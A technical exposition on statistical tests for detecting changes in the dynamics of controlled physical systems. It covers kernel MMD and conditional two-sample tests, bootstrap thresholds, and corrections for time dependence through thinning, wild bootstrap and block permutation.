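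Scale also matters for transitions. If a computer samples a pendulum every few milliseconds, x′ is almost equal to x, and a heavier weight changes x′ by an amount that is tiny relative to the kernel width. The designer can replace x′ with the increment x′ − x, rescaled to unit spread, or with the error of a model's prediction.

### Prediction errors

The prediction error is e(k) = x(k+1) − f(x(k), u(k)). If f is exact, the error is just the process noise, whichever states the controller visits, which explains the zero in the table. The errors are then also independent from one step to the next, so the test can use all of them without thinning. A learned f is never exact, and its systematic error recurs while the system stays near the same state, so successive errors are somewhat dependent.

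The first example shows why a monitor should not simply wait for large errors. The reference model predicts 0.5x, and its errors have variance 0.75. After the change to a = 0.9, the error is 0.4x + w, with variance 0.16 + 0.19 = 0.35. The model is now wrong, but the variance of its errors has fallen by more than half because the new system is less noisy. A two-sample test reacts to a decrease as readily as to an increase.

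A test on the prediction errors can still miss a change. If the noise after the change had variance 0.41, the errors would again be normal with variance 0.75, exactly matching the reference distribution. But the errors would be correlated with the state, so a test on pairs (x, e) would detect the change. These pairs carry the same information as (x, x′), so a test on them is also sensitive to the controller.

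A flawed model makes the test sensitive to the controller again, even without pairs. Suppose the model learned for the second system is 0.7x + u. Its errors are 0.2x + w, with variance 1.21 under the first controller and 1.05 under the second, and with a large enough sample the test raises an alarm over this difference. The alarm may be useful, since it indicates that the model's accuracy depends on where the controller takes the machine, but it is wrong as a report of a new context.

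### Checking a learned model against data

Much of the recent interest in these comparisons comes from people who want to know whether a learned model behaves like the real system. Solowjow and colleagues suggest the simplest procedure: run the model, collect the states it produces and test them against sensor measurements. The test works on raw data, so it doesn't need a second fitted model that might add its own error. On motion-sensor recordings of people walking, it outperformed standard baselines at identifying the trajectories recorded with a knee orthosis. But as the first example shows, such a test can pass a model with entirely wrong dynamics if its long-run distribution of states is right.

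In *Learning effective stochastic predator and prey dynamics across physical and biological systems*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026) fit a stochastic model with two networks. One gives the average motion of two quantities, such as predator and prey populations, and the other gives the size and correlation of the random fluctuations. On a simulated system with known equations, they found that short-time trajectory error cannot assess the fluctuations by itself. They pair it with measures of the distribution of one-step transitions and the distribution of states visited in the long run. An MMD could serve as either measure.

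Comparing states and comparing transitions catch different faults. Detecting the change in the first example requires comparing transitions. For a slowly relaxing system, comparing states can be far more revealing. If the next state is ax plus noise with unit variance, raising a from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the stationary variance from about 50 to about 100, but it changes the predicted next state by only 0.005x, which at typical states is a few hundredths of the noise's standard deviation.

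Checking a model also has an advantage over comparing two recordings, because a program can evaluate the model at any state and input. It can draw a next state from the model for each recorded state and input, then compare these artificial transitions with the real ones. Both samples then have the same distribution of (x, u), so any difference must come from the response. The model must predict a distribution over next states, and the retained transitions must still be approximately independent.

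### Measured conditions and learned features

Some conditions outside the state can be measured, such as the electrical loads on a grid or the wind around a drone. A test can compare these conditions directly, before any trajectory has gone wrong. But most shifts in load or wind are harmless, and a plain two-sample test would flag them all.

*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a different null hypothesis, that the share of operating conditions leading to a violation, such as a swing beyond a set angle, is still below a tolerated level. Training uses recorded conditions and the trajectories that followed. An encoder network maps each condition to a point in a unit cube, and a recurrent network uses that point to reconstruct the trajectory. The training loss puts extra weight on reconstructions that understate a violation, and a second term, which can be an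 MMD, pushes the encoded points towards a uniform distribution. In operation, the program encodes new conditions and tests how far their distribution departs from uniform, with a threshold calibrated over the whole range of safe regimes.

Zheng and colleagues report that their method balanced false alarms against statistical power on simulated systems and a standard 39-node power grid model, while each of the other methods failed in at least one setting. Their guarantee holds only for large samples and rests on an assumption about how the encoded points of safe and unsafe conditions behave under a shift. A more basic limit is that their setting treats the physical parameters as unknown but fixed. If someone attaches a weight to the pole and no sensor measures it, the recorded conditions stay the same, so the test cannot detect the change.

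A test on learned features φ(x) has no power against a change that φ discards, so learned features in general carry the same risk as a kernel tuned to known loads.

### Comparing responses from the same state

The difficulty with the controller disappears if the test conditions on the state and input, so that it compares how two systems respond from the same starting point. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), earlier titled *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, presents such a test. Let v = (x, u) be the state and input together, and let E₁(v) and E₂(v) be the average next state that each system produces from v. The null hypothesis at each v of interest is E₁(v) = E₂(v). The test returns the set of points where it rejects this hypothesis, so an engineer learns where the responses differ as well as whether they do.

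Two recordings almost never contain the same v, so the test has to infer the response at v from neighbouring points. This only works if responses can't vary arbitrarily between neighbours. Massiani and colleagues recall a known result that, without restrictions on the conditional distributions, no test can both keep a prescribed false alarm rate and have useful power. They therefore use a regression method with error bounds and explicitly adopt its assumptions.

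The method is kernel ridge regression. For recorded points v₁, …, v_n and next states y₁, …, y_n, it chooses the function f that minimises

Σ ‖y_i − f(v_i)‖² + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is the norm from the kernel's function space, and λ > 0 sets the penalty on steep functions. The solution is explicit. If K is the matrix of kernel values between recorded points, and k(v) is the vector of kernel values between v and those points, then f(v) = k(v)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y. The same quantities give a measure of how well the data cover v:

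σ²(v) = k(v, v) − k(v)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(v).

With a Gaussian kernel, σ(v) is near zero among many data points and 1 far away from all of them.

For a one-dimensional response, the theorem bounds the error of f as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(v) − E(v)| ≤ β σ(v) for all v, where β = S + (ρ/√λ) · √( 2 ln( √det(I + K/λ) / δ ) ).

S is an upper bound on the norm of the true response E, and ρ is the scale of the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian (roughly, without heavy tails). If the state has d components with equal, independent noise in each, the term with ρ grows by a factor of √d.

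The test fits f₁ to the reference data and f₂ to the deployment data, calculates the bounds B₁(v) = β₁σ₁(v) and B₂(v) = β₂σ₂(v), and rejects at v if

‖f₁(v) − f₂(v)‖ > B₁(v) + B₂(v).

The probability of a false rejection anywhere is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This is because, when both systems have the same average response E(v), the distance between f₁(v) and f₂(v) is at most the sum of their distances from E(v). That sum can exceed B₁(v) + B₂(v) only if at least one of the two bounds has failed.

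The bounds hold for all v at once and, in this version of the theorem, at every sample size, so the designer can inspect the whole map of rejections without further correction. Massiani and colleagues also prove a version for independent transitions, which requires weaker assumptions about the kernel but holds only at one fixed sample size.

### Why the data may be dependent

Unlike the MMD threshold, the regression bound holds no matter how the points v_i were generated. It requires only that the next state is the system's response to v_i plus noise that has mean zero given v_i and the whole past. The next point may depend on all earlier noise, and the controller may use earlier data to choose its inputs. The accumulated effect of the noise is then a martingale, a sum whose next increment has mean zero given the past, so martingale inequalities replace those for independent sums.

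The test can use every recorded transition without thinning, and the system need not have a stationary distribution. But there is still a strict requirement that v contain everything that influences the next state, except fresh noise and a context that stays fixed within each record. An unrecorded motor delay violates this requirement.

### The price of the guarantee

The first linear example shows how much extra data the conditional test needs. The kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ restricts f to straight lines through zero. The norm of a line is the absolute value of its slope, so setting S = 1 covers every stable system of this form. With λ = 1, 400 transitions from each system, known noise levels and δ₁ = δ₂ = 2.5%, the bounds are about 0.21|x| and 0.13|x|. The test rejects when the fitted slopes differ by more than 0.34, and it detects the true difference of 0.4 nearly nine times in ten. An ordinary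 large-sample comparison of two slopes would need a difference of only about 0.1, so the conditional test needs roughly twelve times as much data to detect a change of a given size. Part of the extra data is needed to make the test valid at every sample size.

The test also bounds the size of a change it fails to detect, which an ordinary test does not do. If the test does not reject at v, the true responses there differ by at most 2(B₁(v) + B₂(v)), with the same probability as before.

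All this depends on S, the prior assumption about smoothness. With a Gaussian kernel, S limits how abruptly the machine may react. The data cannot confirm this limit, because the response could have a sharp feature between the recorded points. A jump, such as when a foot strikes the ground or a joint breaks loose from friction, has no finite norm in the kernel's function space, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

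The test as described compares only average responses, so it misses a worn joint that merely adds jitter. One remedy is to regress the pair (y, y²) in place of y, which adds the variance to the comparison. More generally, a second kernel κ on the next states turns the statistic into a conditional version of the MMD. Its value at v is

√( a₁ᵀC₁₁a₁ − 2a₁ᵀC₁₂a₂ + a₂ᵀC₂₂a₂ ).

The matrices C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ contain the κ-similarities within and between the two samples of next states, and the weights are aᵢ = (Kᵢ + λI)⁻¹kᵢ(v). These weights make transitions that started near v count most, whereas the ordinary MMD weights every point equally.

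Massiani and colleagues tested the choice of κ on data sets of 100 points. The noise had mean zero in both sets, but it followed a single bell curve in one and a mixture of two in the other. A Gaussian κ detected the difference reliably, but a linear κ, which compares only averages, rejected no more often than by chance. When only the averages differed, a narrow Gaussian κ missed the change more often than a linear one.

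### Thresholds from resampled data

Designers rarely know S and ρ, and the bounds hold for the worst case that these two allow. In practice, Massiani and colleagues keep the form βσ(v) and estimate β by a bootstrap, that is, by resampling the recorded data:

1. From one record of n transitions, draw two new data sets of n transitions each, with replacement.
2. Fit both, and find the smallest β at which the test would not reject anywhere on a chosen set of points.
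3. Repeat this several hundred times, and take the value of β that only a fraction α/2 of the repetitions exceed.
4. Do the same for the other record, and use the two values in the test.

Both resampled data sets come from the same system, so any difference between them is due to chance. Bootstrapping makes the test much more powerful. In simulations with the true noise variance supplied, the theoretical thresholds were so conservative that the error rates hardly changed with α, while the bootstrapped test kept its false-alarm rate within α and missed fewer changes as α rose. But the theorem no longer applies. Massiani and colleagues call the procedure heuristic and calibrate it for a single test, not for repeated ones. They also found that it raised too many false alarms when the data sets were small.

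Less obviously, the conditional test can also lack comparable data when the controller changes, which is the case that motivated the test. In the second linear example, u is always 0 in the reference data and always −0.4x in the deployment data. The recorded points v therefore lie on two lines that cross only at the origin, so the two datasets share no state and input except at x = 0. Leaving u out of v would be worse, because the test would then compare 0.9x with 0.5x and wrongly report a change of dynamics.

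With u included and the kernel k(v, v′) = xx′ + uu′, the theoretical test handles the missing overlap correctly. At v = (x, −0.4x), the reference fit predicts about 0.9x, because its data contain no inputs, and the deployment fit predicts about 0.5x, a difference of about 0.4|x|. The reference data give no information about the u direction, so σ₁ is at least 0.4|x| there. S must be at least 1.35 to cover the true response, so the bound is at least 0.54|x|. The difference is below this bound, so the test does not flag a new context.

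The bootstrap lacks this protection, because every resampled reference data set also has u = 0 and so cannot show how wrong the fit may be where u ≠ 0. For 400 transitions per record and α = 5%, it gives β₁ ≈ 1.6 when λ = 1, and the test detects no change. When λ = 10, it gives β₁ ≈ 0.5, and the test gives a false alarm. Both values of λ shrink the fitted slopes by less than 2%, so an engineer would have little reason to prefer one over the other. The remedy is to make the records overlap, for instance by adding a small random input or a chirp under every controller, and to test only at points that both records cover.

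Kernel tests of conditional independence are also sensitive to tuning. They apply here because two systems respond alike from v if the next state is independent of the system's label once v is known. Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, note that these tests rely heavily on ridge regression, so they are poorly calibrated without tuning, and tuning them takes a lot of computation.

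### Error rates in simulation

Massiani and colleagues measured error rates on artificial data whose average responses were randomly generated smooth functions of two variables. Each data set had 100 points with normally distributed noise. They estimated each error rate from 100 pairs of data sets and averaged it over 100 runs. For comparison, they used a test by Hu and Lei that estimates how the two conditional densities differ and summarizes the result in one statistic. They gave this test a considerable advantage by supplying the true noise distribution.

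When the two functions were identical, both tests kept the false alarm rate at the chosen level. As the difference between the functions grew, both tests missed it less often, with similar error rates. The conditional test had more power when the functions differed only by a bump around the origin of a larger domain and few data points fell near it, even though the other test was now given the exact density ratios. Averaging over all points dilutes a local difference, and comparing at each point avoids this. A robot joint that sticks only near the end of its range is an example of such a local difference.

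These experiments favour the method in two ways. The functions came from the space that the test assumes, with the same kernel and width, so the results give little evidence about how the test performs with a wrong kernel. The inputs in both data sets also came from the same distribution, so the experiments do not measure the false alarm rate after a change of controller, where the bootstrap is weakest.

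### Monitoring a system that switches

Another experiment is closer to how a detector would operate in practice. The system is x(k+1) = A x(k) + w(k), with a d-dimensional state and normal noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each component. A is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection), so it preserves the length of x. The noise therefore accumulates, and for d = 16 the average squared length grows from 1 to 1.64 over 400 steps. The system has no stationary distribution, so a test that compares stationary distributions would not apply.

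Five trajectories of 400 steps provide 2,000 reference transitions. At every step of a running trajectory, the program then tests the latest 50 transitions against the reference, using a linear kernel, a 5% significance level and 100 bootstrap resamples. After 200 steps, the matrix A switches to A′, another rotation at a chosen distance from A.

The statistic crossed the threshold before the window had filled with transitions from the new dynamics. Massiani and colleagues repeated the experiment in several dimensions, using 100 choices of data and 50 of the matrix. With the same amount of data, the test detected only larger changes in higher dimensions. They varied the size of the change only for d = 16, so the experiment does not establish how the smallest detectable change grows with d. They ran no competing detector and present the experiment as an illustration, without claiming that their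 test is better.

They also offer an explanation for the loss of power. After the switch, σ for the reference data rose relative to σ for the window at the states the system was now visiting. The new dynamics had taken the system in directions that the reference trajectories had hardly explored, and there are more such directions in higher dimensions. The reference bound B₁(v) = β₁σ₁(v) widens there and raises the threshold, so a change of context can reduce the test's power to detect it.

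A monitor can report σ₁(v) along with the test result. If the test does not reject and σ₁(v) is small, the response is probably close to the reference. If σ₁(v) is large, the machine has reached states where the reference data are not enough to tell whether the response has changed, and a dynamics model trained on those data is unreliable there whether or not the context has changed.

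## Dependence in time and how to correct for it

An MMD test on states or whole transitions needs independent points, unlike the conditional test of Massiani and colleagues. Its threshold is based on how much two samples of independent points differ by chance, but two stretches of a trajectory usually differ by more, even when the context is the same.

A linear system shows how much more. Let

x(k+1) = 0.98 x(k) + w(k),

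with independent normal noise, scaled so that x has a stationary variance of 1. States j steps apart then have a correlation of 0.98^j, and a displacement takes 34 steps to shrink by half. With ρ = 0.98, the average of n successive states has variance

(1/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/n) ρ^j] ≈ (1/n) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

where j runs from 1 to n − 1. The last factor is 99. The effective sample size is the number of independent points that would estimate the average equally well, here n/99. A record of 2,500 steps is worth about 25 independent readings, and matching 400 independent readings takes 39,600 steps.

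Only a longer record adds information; faster sampling does not. Doubling the sampling rate raises the coefficient to √0.98, or about 0.99, and the factor to 198, so twice as many readings are still equivalent to 25 independent ones.

The effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. The squared state loses its correlation twice as fast as the state itself, so 2,500 steps estimate its average about as precisely as 50 independent points would. The MMD combines many such averages. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, two records of 2,500 steps from this same system have an average squared MMD (biased estimate) of about 0.021, roughly the same as two sets of 40 independent points. The threshold for 2,500 independent normal points is 0.00095, so a test that uses it raises a false alarm in nearly every run. Even the distribution-free threshold, 0.0095 on this scale, is below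 the average squared MMD.

Permutation fails for the same reason. Shuffling single points breaks up the slow drifts within each record, so the shuffled statistics look like those of 2,500 independent points. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, tested this on a Gibbs sampler, which draws from a distribution by updating one coordinate at a time, so each draw depends on the last. Successive draws had a correlation of about 0.88. At the 5% level and with 500 points per sample, the permutation test rejected a true null hypothesis in 4% of runs when both samples were independent, in 53% when one came from the sampler, and in 68% when both did. On synthetic sounds with slowly varying waveforms, it rejected in at least 96% of runs.

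### Mixing

Solowjow and colleagues correct for dependence by waiting between samples. They assume that the system is stationary, so that shifting any set of sampling times by the same amount leaves the joint distribution of the states unchanged, and ergodic, so that averages over one long trajectory approach averages over the stationary distribution. Neither assumption ensures that states far apart in time are nearly independent. That requires mixing, which means that the dependence between states fades as the time between them grows. How strong this assumption is depends on how the dependence is measured.

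The classical measure of dependence in time is the β-mixing coefficient, β(a). Each event that involves both the past up to time s and the future from time s + a onwards has an actual probability and a probability it would have if past and future were independent. β(a) is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all such events. A process is β-mixing if β(a) goes to zero as a grows.

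β(a) covers every event, including the event that the test raises an alarm. Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues (2025) state in *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* that treating m pieces of a record as independent changes a probability by at most (m − 1)β(a) when the pieces are separated by gaps of length a. For the system with coefficient 0.98, β(a) is about 0.98^a/π at long gaps. If a test keeps 50 points from each of two records, with gaps of about 400 steps, dependence therefore adds at most one percentage point to its false alarm rate. Each record must then be about 20,000 steps long.

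Some harmless systems are not β-mixing, however. Let x(k+1) = x(k)/2 + c(k), where a coin toss sets c(k) to 0 or 1/2. The stationary distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. In binary notation, each step moves the digits of x one place to the right and puts a random digit in front. The digits of x(k) remain in x(k+a) from place a + 1 onwards, so the exact later state determines the earlier one, and β(a) equals 1 for every a. But changing x(k) shifts x(k+a) by at most 2^(−a), which is about a millionth after 20 steps, and no sensor or kernel of ordinary width would detect that.

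Solowjow and colleagues therefore measure the dependence with the MMD. A process is MMD-mixing if the MMD between the joint distribution of two segments and the product of their separate distributions goes to zero as the gap a between them grows. The segments have finite length, whereas β(a) involves the whole past and future. In the weak form, each segment is a single state, so the condition concerns only the pair (x(s), x(s+a)). Every β-mixing process is MMD-mixing for any bounded kernel, because the MMD is at most a constant times the difference that β(a) measures. The process in the coin example is MMD-mixing but not β-mixing, and so are many deterministic systems, whose past determines their future exactly.

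The weaker condition gives a weaker guarantee. A small MMD limits how much the averages of smooth functions can differ, but an alarm either occurs or doesn't, and no counterpart of the penalty (m − 1)β(a) follows for it. The main proposition of Solowjow and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the retained data are i.i.d. They add that some correlation always remains in practice, but that a longer gap between retained points makes it as small as the user likes.

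### Estimating the time shift

The method needs a gap a* after which the dependence is negligible. To find it, Solowjow and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the MMD between a joint distribution and the product of its two marginals. The procedure starts from m independent trajectories of the same system:

1. Take two states from each trajectory, one at time s and one at time s + a.
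2. Compute the m × m matrix K of similarities among the states at time s, and the matrix L of similarities among those at time s + a.
3. Estimate the squared criterion as (1/m²) · trace(KHLH), where H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ subtracts row and column averages.
4. Increase a until the estimate falls below the threshold of the independence test, and call that gap a*.

The estimate is large when trajectories that are similar at time s are also similar at time s + a. The trajectories have to be separate because pairs from a single trajectory would depend on one another, and the independence test would then be affected by the same dependence in time that it is meant to address.

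Once the program has a*, it keeps only the states at a*, 2a*, 3a* and so on from both records and runs the ordinary MMD test on them. Baumann and Schön thin their pendulum data in this way, using every 50th sample.

The table shows how thinning affects a record of 2,500 steps with coefficient 0.98. The last column gives the false alarm rate for a test that compares two averages, using a threshold that would give a 5% rate if the points were independent.

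| Steps between retained points | Points kept | Correlation of neighbours | Effective sample size | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.98 | 25 | 84% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.36 | 23 | 18% |
| 75 | 33 | 0.22 | 21 | 12% |
| 150 | 16 | 0.05 | 15 | 6% |

Keeping only every 50th reading discards 98% of the data but almost none of the information about the average, because neighbouring readings are nearly identical. However, the false alarm rate is still more than three times the 5% target. Bringing it close to the target means losing about 40% of the information.

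Both records need the same treatment, and Solowjow and colleagues warn that a* must correspond to the slower system if the two mix at different speeds. An engineer can record many trajectories in the known conditions before deployment, but a new context supplies only one, from which the procedure cannot estimate a*. Suppose that the reference system has coefficient 0.9, so a gap of 28 steps brings its correlation down to 0.05. If a heavier load raises the coefficient to 0.98, the correlation at that gap is 0.57. If two records from the slow context were later compared using this gap, the test would find a significant difference about 30% of the time, and the detector would report a new context even though this one had been recorded before.

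### Undetected dependence

The rule for a* stops when the independence test no longer finds dependence, but what this failure to reject means depends on the number of trajectories. For example, suppose an ordinary correlation test replaces the HSIC for the system with coefficient 0.98. The true correlation falls to the test's 5% threshold after about 46 steps with 25 trajectories, 103 with 250, and 160 with 2,500. Having less data therefore leads to a shorter gap. Stopping at the first gap that passes makes the problem worse, because each gap tested is another chance to miss the dependence.

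The two-dimensional linear system that Solowjow and colleagues use as an illustration shows this. They plotted its first 100 states, which cluster in one region, next to states taken 75 steps apart, which spread over the whole stationary distribution. The HSIC estimate first fell below its threshold at a gap of 75 steps. But the system's printed matrix has a dominant eigenvalue of about 0.977, so states 75 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.977^75, or about 0.18, along the slow direction. A plain correlation test along that direction would detect this dependence about four times in five if it used 250 trajectories, the number in the general set-up that this example modifies.

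A correlation of 0.18 raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 10% when two such thinned records are compared for a difference in averages along the slow direction. Reducing the correlation to 0.05 would take 131 steps.

The rule can fail more badly when the sensor measures only part of the state. For example, if a lightly damped pendulum swings under random pushes and the sensor reports only its angle, the angle a quarter of a period later is almost uncorrelated with the present one. If the data are Gaussian, the two angles are then nearly independent, so the rule may choose that gap. But half a period later the angle is close to the negative of its present value, so each retained point depends strongly on the one two places before it. Solowjow and colleagues acknowledge that their test strictly needs all retained points to be jointly independent, and they name an extension of the HSIC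 that checks this, but their experiments check only points a single gap apart. Plotting the criterion well beyond the first gap that passes is a simple safeguard.

### What the experiments found

Solowjow and colleagues ran their largest experiment on 500 random linear systems with between 1 and 100 dimensions. Linear systems are convenient because their stationary distribution is normal with a computable covariance. For each system, they estimated a* from 250 trajectories of 20,000 steps. They excluded 81 systems whose a* exceeded 200, the longest gap that leaves 100 points in 20,000 steps. For each remaining system, they tested 100 thinned points from one trajectory against 100 points drawn directly from the stationary distribution. Any rejection was therefore a false alarm, and they counted 4.

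A test with an exact 5% false-alarm rate would have rejected about 21 of the remaining 419 systems. Solowjow and colleagues take the 4 rejections as a sign of high precision, but so few rejections mean that the threshold must have been well above the exact one. With such a threshold, a fair amount of dependence can remain after thinning before false alarms become frequent. Also, only one of the two samples was a thinned trajectory, whereas a detector compares two thinned trajectories. The 81 excluded systems are the hardest to thin.

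The theory is harder to apply to the Lorenz system, a set of three noise-free differential equations with chaotic solutions. Solowjow and colleagues offer only empirical evidence that the system is MMD-mixing. Using 100 trajectories, they detected no dependence between states 20 time units apart, or at longer gaps up to 99. They compared the standard system with a copy in which one coefficient was 6 instead of 10. With 300 points from each, the test distinguished the two 95% of the time. It raised a false alarm in 2.67% of comparisons between two runs of the standard system, below the 5% level. At their usual sampling step of 0.1 time units, thinning keeps one sample in 200, so 300 points require 60,000 samples.

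They also deliberately broke their rule by taking 100 points from a stretch of only 10 time units, half the required gap, and the false alarm rate was 51%.

In the experiment closest to an application, people walked on a treadmill with a motion sensor on each shoe, once normally and once with an orthosis that kept the left knee straight. Both recordings existed for 35 people, which gave 70 trajectories of angular velocity with roughly 14,000 readings each. The dependence between readings faded after about five footsteps. A gap of around 600 readings, or 6 seconds, would have been closer to the theory but would have left too few points, so Solowjow and colleagues used a gap of 400 and kept 25 points from each trajectory.

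To classify a trajectory, the program computed its MMD to each of the other 69 and copied the label of the nearest one. This was right in 95.7% of cases. Two standard classifiers, a support vector machine and logistic regression, were right in 86.9% and 92.5% of cases using 19 hand-made features such as extreme values and dominant frequencies. The MMD method recognised 99.99% of the unrestricted trajectories, which implies that it recognised about 91% of those with the orthosis.

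This result is good evidence for the MMD as a measure of similarity between gaits, but it provides little evidence about the test, because a nearest-neighbour rule has no threshold and no false alarm rate. Leftover dependence makes every distance noisier, but the program only has to find the smallest one. The comparison also somewhat favours the MMD, because each of its classifications could use 69 labelled trajectories, while the other classifiers were trained on about 47 in three-fold cross-validation.

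The estimate of a* is also open to doubt. Solowjow and colleagues treat the 70 trajectories as independent, though each person supplied two. They also pool people who walk differently, so a reading carries some information about who is walking, and therefore about all of that person's later readings, however long the gap. In a large enough pool, the HSIC would never reach zero, even if each person's gait mixed quickly.

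### Transients and motions that never mix

A system that never mixes has no a*, which Solowjow and colleagues regard as a useful warning that the test does not apply. Their example is a point that moves around a circle in steps of π/10 from a random starting angle. The estimated dependence stayed constant at every gap, as it should, since the starting angle determines every later position. They describe the system as ergodic, which is not quite right, because the point visits only 20 positions before returning to its start, so some long-run averages depend on where it began. If the step were an irrational fraction of a full turn, the system would be ergodic but still would not mix.

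The same example shows that dependence does not always cause false alarms. A hundred successive positions are five laps over 20 evenly spaced points, so any two runs are almost identical under a kernel of ordinary width, and the MMD is smaller than for independent points. If the program keeps every 20th position instead, each record is one point repeated, and almost any two runs look completely different. Machines with a regular cycle, such as a pump or a robot that repeats one movement, behave much like this example. Thinning at a multiple of the cycle time keeps only one phase of the cycle, so comparing two thinned records mostly shows the phase at which each one started.

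Transients pose a different problem. The designer has to discard the start of each record, because the test applies only to systems that have settled. With coefficient 0.98, a displacement of three standard deviations takes about 170 steps to fall to a tenth of a standard deviation. Starting the system at its average, as Solowjow and colleagues do with their linear systems, removes the displacement but not the whole transient, since the spread has to build up from zero. After 50 steps the variance has reached 87% of its final value. (Their tests use data from the end of each trajectory, where this no longer matters.)

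The transient after a context change often matters most for detection. A machine that has just picked up a load is not yet in the stationary distribution of the new context, and waiting until it gets there delays detection. A test run during the transient can detect that something happened, but it can't distinguish a new load from a restart or a knock.

### Resampling that preserves the dependence

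Chwialkowski and colleagues call heavy thinning wasteful and keep all the points. Their wild bootstrap leaves the statistic alone and corrects the threshold. For records of equal length n, pair the i-th reference point with the i-th deployment point and let

h(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ).

The biased squared MMD is the average of h(i, j) over all i and j. To imitate its behaviour under the null hypothesis, the program generates a random sequence of weights

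W(t) = e^(−1/l) W(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) ε(t),

where the ε(t) are independent standard normal numbers, and averages W(i)W(j)h(i, j) instead. It repeats this with many new sequences and takes the value that only 5% of the results exceed as the threshold.

The weights have mean zero, so they cancel any systematic difference between the two records. They change slowly, over about l steps, so neighbouring points receive nearly the same weight and the imitation preserves their dependence. Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that, as the records grow, the false alarm rate approaches the chosen level and the power approaches one. The proof assumes that the records are stationary, that their dependence fades fast enough, and that l grows more slowly than n.

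On the Gibbs sampler, the wild bootstrap wrongly rejected in 5.2% and 6.0% of runs, compared with 53% and 68% for permutation. A variant that first subtracts the average of the weights has more power, but it wrongly rejected in about 10% of runs. The sound records had different lengths, and only a variant of this second kind applied to them. As the records grew from 300 and 200 points to 900 and 600, its false alarm rate fell from 14.5% to 11.4%, and its detection rate for a real difference rose from 60% to 99.5%.

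The bootstrap requires choosing l instead of a*. Chwialkowski and colleagues used l = 20 throughout. That would be far too short for the system with coefficient 0.98, because the weights would leave out most of the correlation. Even in a record long enough to make the bootstrap's own random error negligible, a comparison of averages at the 5% level would have a false alarm rate of about 29% with l = 20 and about 8% with l = 200. In a record of 2,500 steps, l = 200 leaves only a dozen or so independent stretches of weights, which makes the threshold unreliable.

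Block permutation is a simpler method based on a similar idea. The program cuts both records into blocks longer than the system's memory and shuffles the labels of whole blocks. Ten blocks of 250 steps from each record of the linear system allow 184,756 relabellings, which is plenty. The test uses every reading, but neighbouring blocks are still slightly dependent where they meet, so a comparison of averages at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of about 8%. *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* (2019) proves that block permutation achieves the chosen false alarm rate in large samples when it is used to test whether two time series are independent of each other. For spatial data, *A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns* (2025) proves under a mixing condition that the estimated MMD goes to zero if the distributions are the same. This is a weaker result,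 because the estimate can go to zero and still exceed a threshold that goes to zero faster.

Changing the statistic can also partly correct for dependence. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) studies permutation tests for regression and for trends, and divides the statistic by an estimate of its standard deviation. The resulting test is exact when the order of the data carries no information, and asymptotically valid for a large class of mixing series.

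### A test without a block length

The newest alternative doesn't require choosing l or a block size. In *Resampling-free Inference for Time Series via RKHS Embedding*, Ghoshal and Shao (2026) look for a change in distribution at an unknown time within one record. They estimate the witness function between the first and last tenths of the record. They then evaluate it on the data in between, which turns each vector into a single number, and look for a jump in the average of these numbers, Z₁, …, Z_m.

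The correction for dependence is easiest to see in their simpler test of whether the average of the Z's is zero. With T for that average, they divide it by W, where

W² = (1/m²) Σ (Z₁ + … + Z_t − tT)²,

and t runs from 1 to m. Strong dependence makes T fluctuate more, but it makes the partial sums wander more by the same factor. The unknown factor cancels, and √m · T/W has the same limiting distribution for every system that mixes fast enough, so one table of thresholds serves all of them.

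In simulations with 200 steps and a coefficient of 0.5, Ghoshal and Shao's change-point test had a false alarm rate of about 6% at the 5% level. The rate for a block bootstrap was 7.1% or 10.4%, depending on the block length. Their test took less than 50 milliseconds per run, while the bootstrap took up to 25 minutes. Their test's power was comparable to or better than the bootstrap's in most settings.

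A coefficient of 0.5 is mild dependence that divides the effective sample size by 3 rather than 99, so these results do not show how the test behaves on a slow machine with a fast sensor. The false-positive rate of a related test, for the independence of two series, rose to 8.4% in one setting with stronger dependence. The change-point test also needs the reference and deployment data to form one continuous record. This suits a robot that picks up a load mid-run, but not a comparison of today's run with one from last week.

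*Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) relaxes the mixing assumption. It proves that a wild bootstrap works for averages in a kernel's function space under near-epoch dependence, which requires only that the recent past of some mixing process, such as the noise, approximately determines the current state. The coin-toss system meets this condition even though the system is not β-mixing. Because the MMD is a distance between two such averages, the theorem could probably be used to build a two-sample test, but the paper's own tests are for independence.

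### Bounds for dependent data

All these corrections are valid only for long records. A bound that holds at a fixed record length would be preferable. Solowjow and colleagues mention such a bound as future work and cite *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (2019) for the kind of technical assumption it requires.

Mirzaei and colleagues give such a bound for averages of vectors, including the mean embeddings in the MMD. They cut a record of n steps into 2m blocks of length τ and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones, which leaves a gap of τ steps between neighboring blocks in each set. Each set then behaves like m independent blocks, apart from the penalty in β(τ), so the effective sample size is m = n/(2τ).

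In earlier bounds of this type, the whole error scales with √(τ/n). In the new bound, the slowly shrinking part depends on V, the average variance of the block averages, which the program can estimate from the same record. The mixing time enters mainly through a second term, roughly 8τ/(3n) times a logarithm, which shrinks faster as n grows. This helps when correlations become negligible long before the states are independent in the strict sense of β-mixing.

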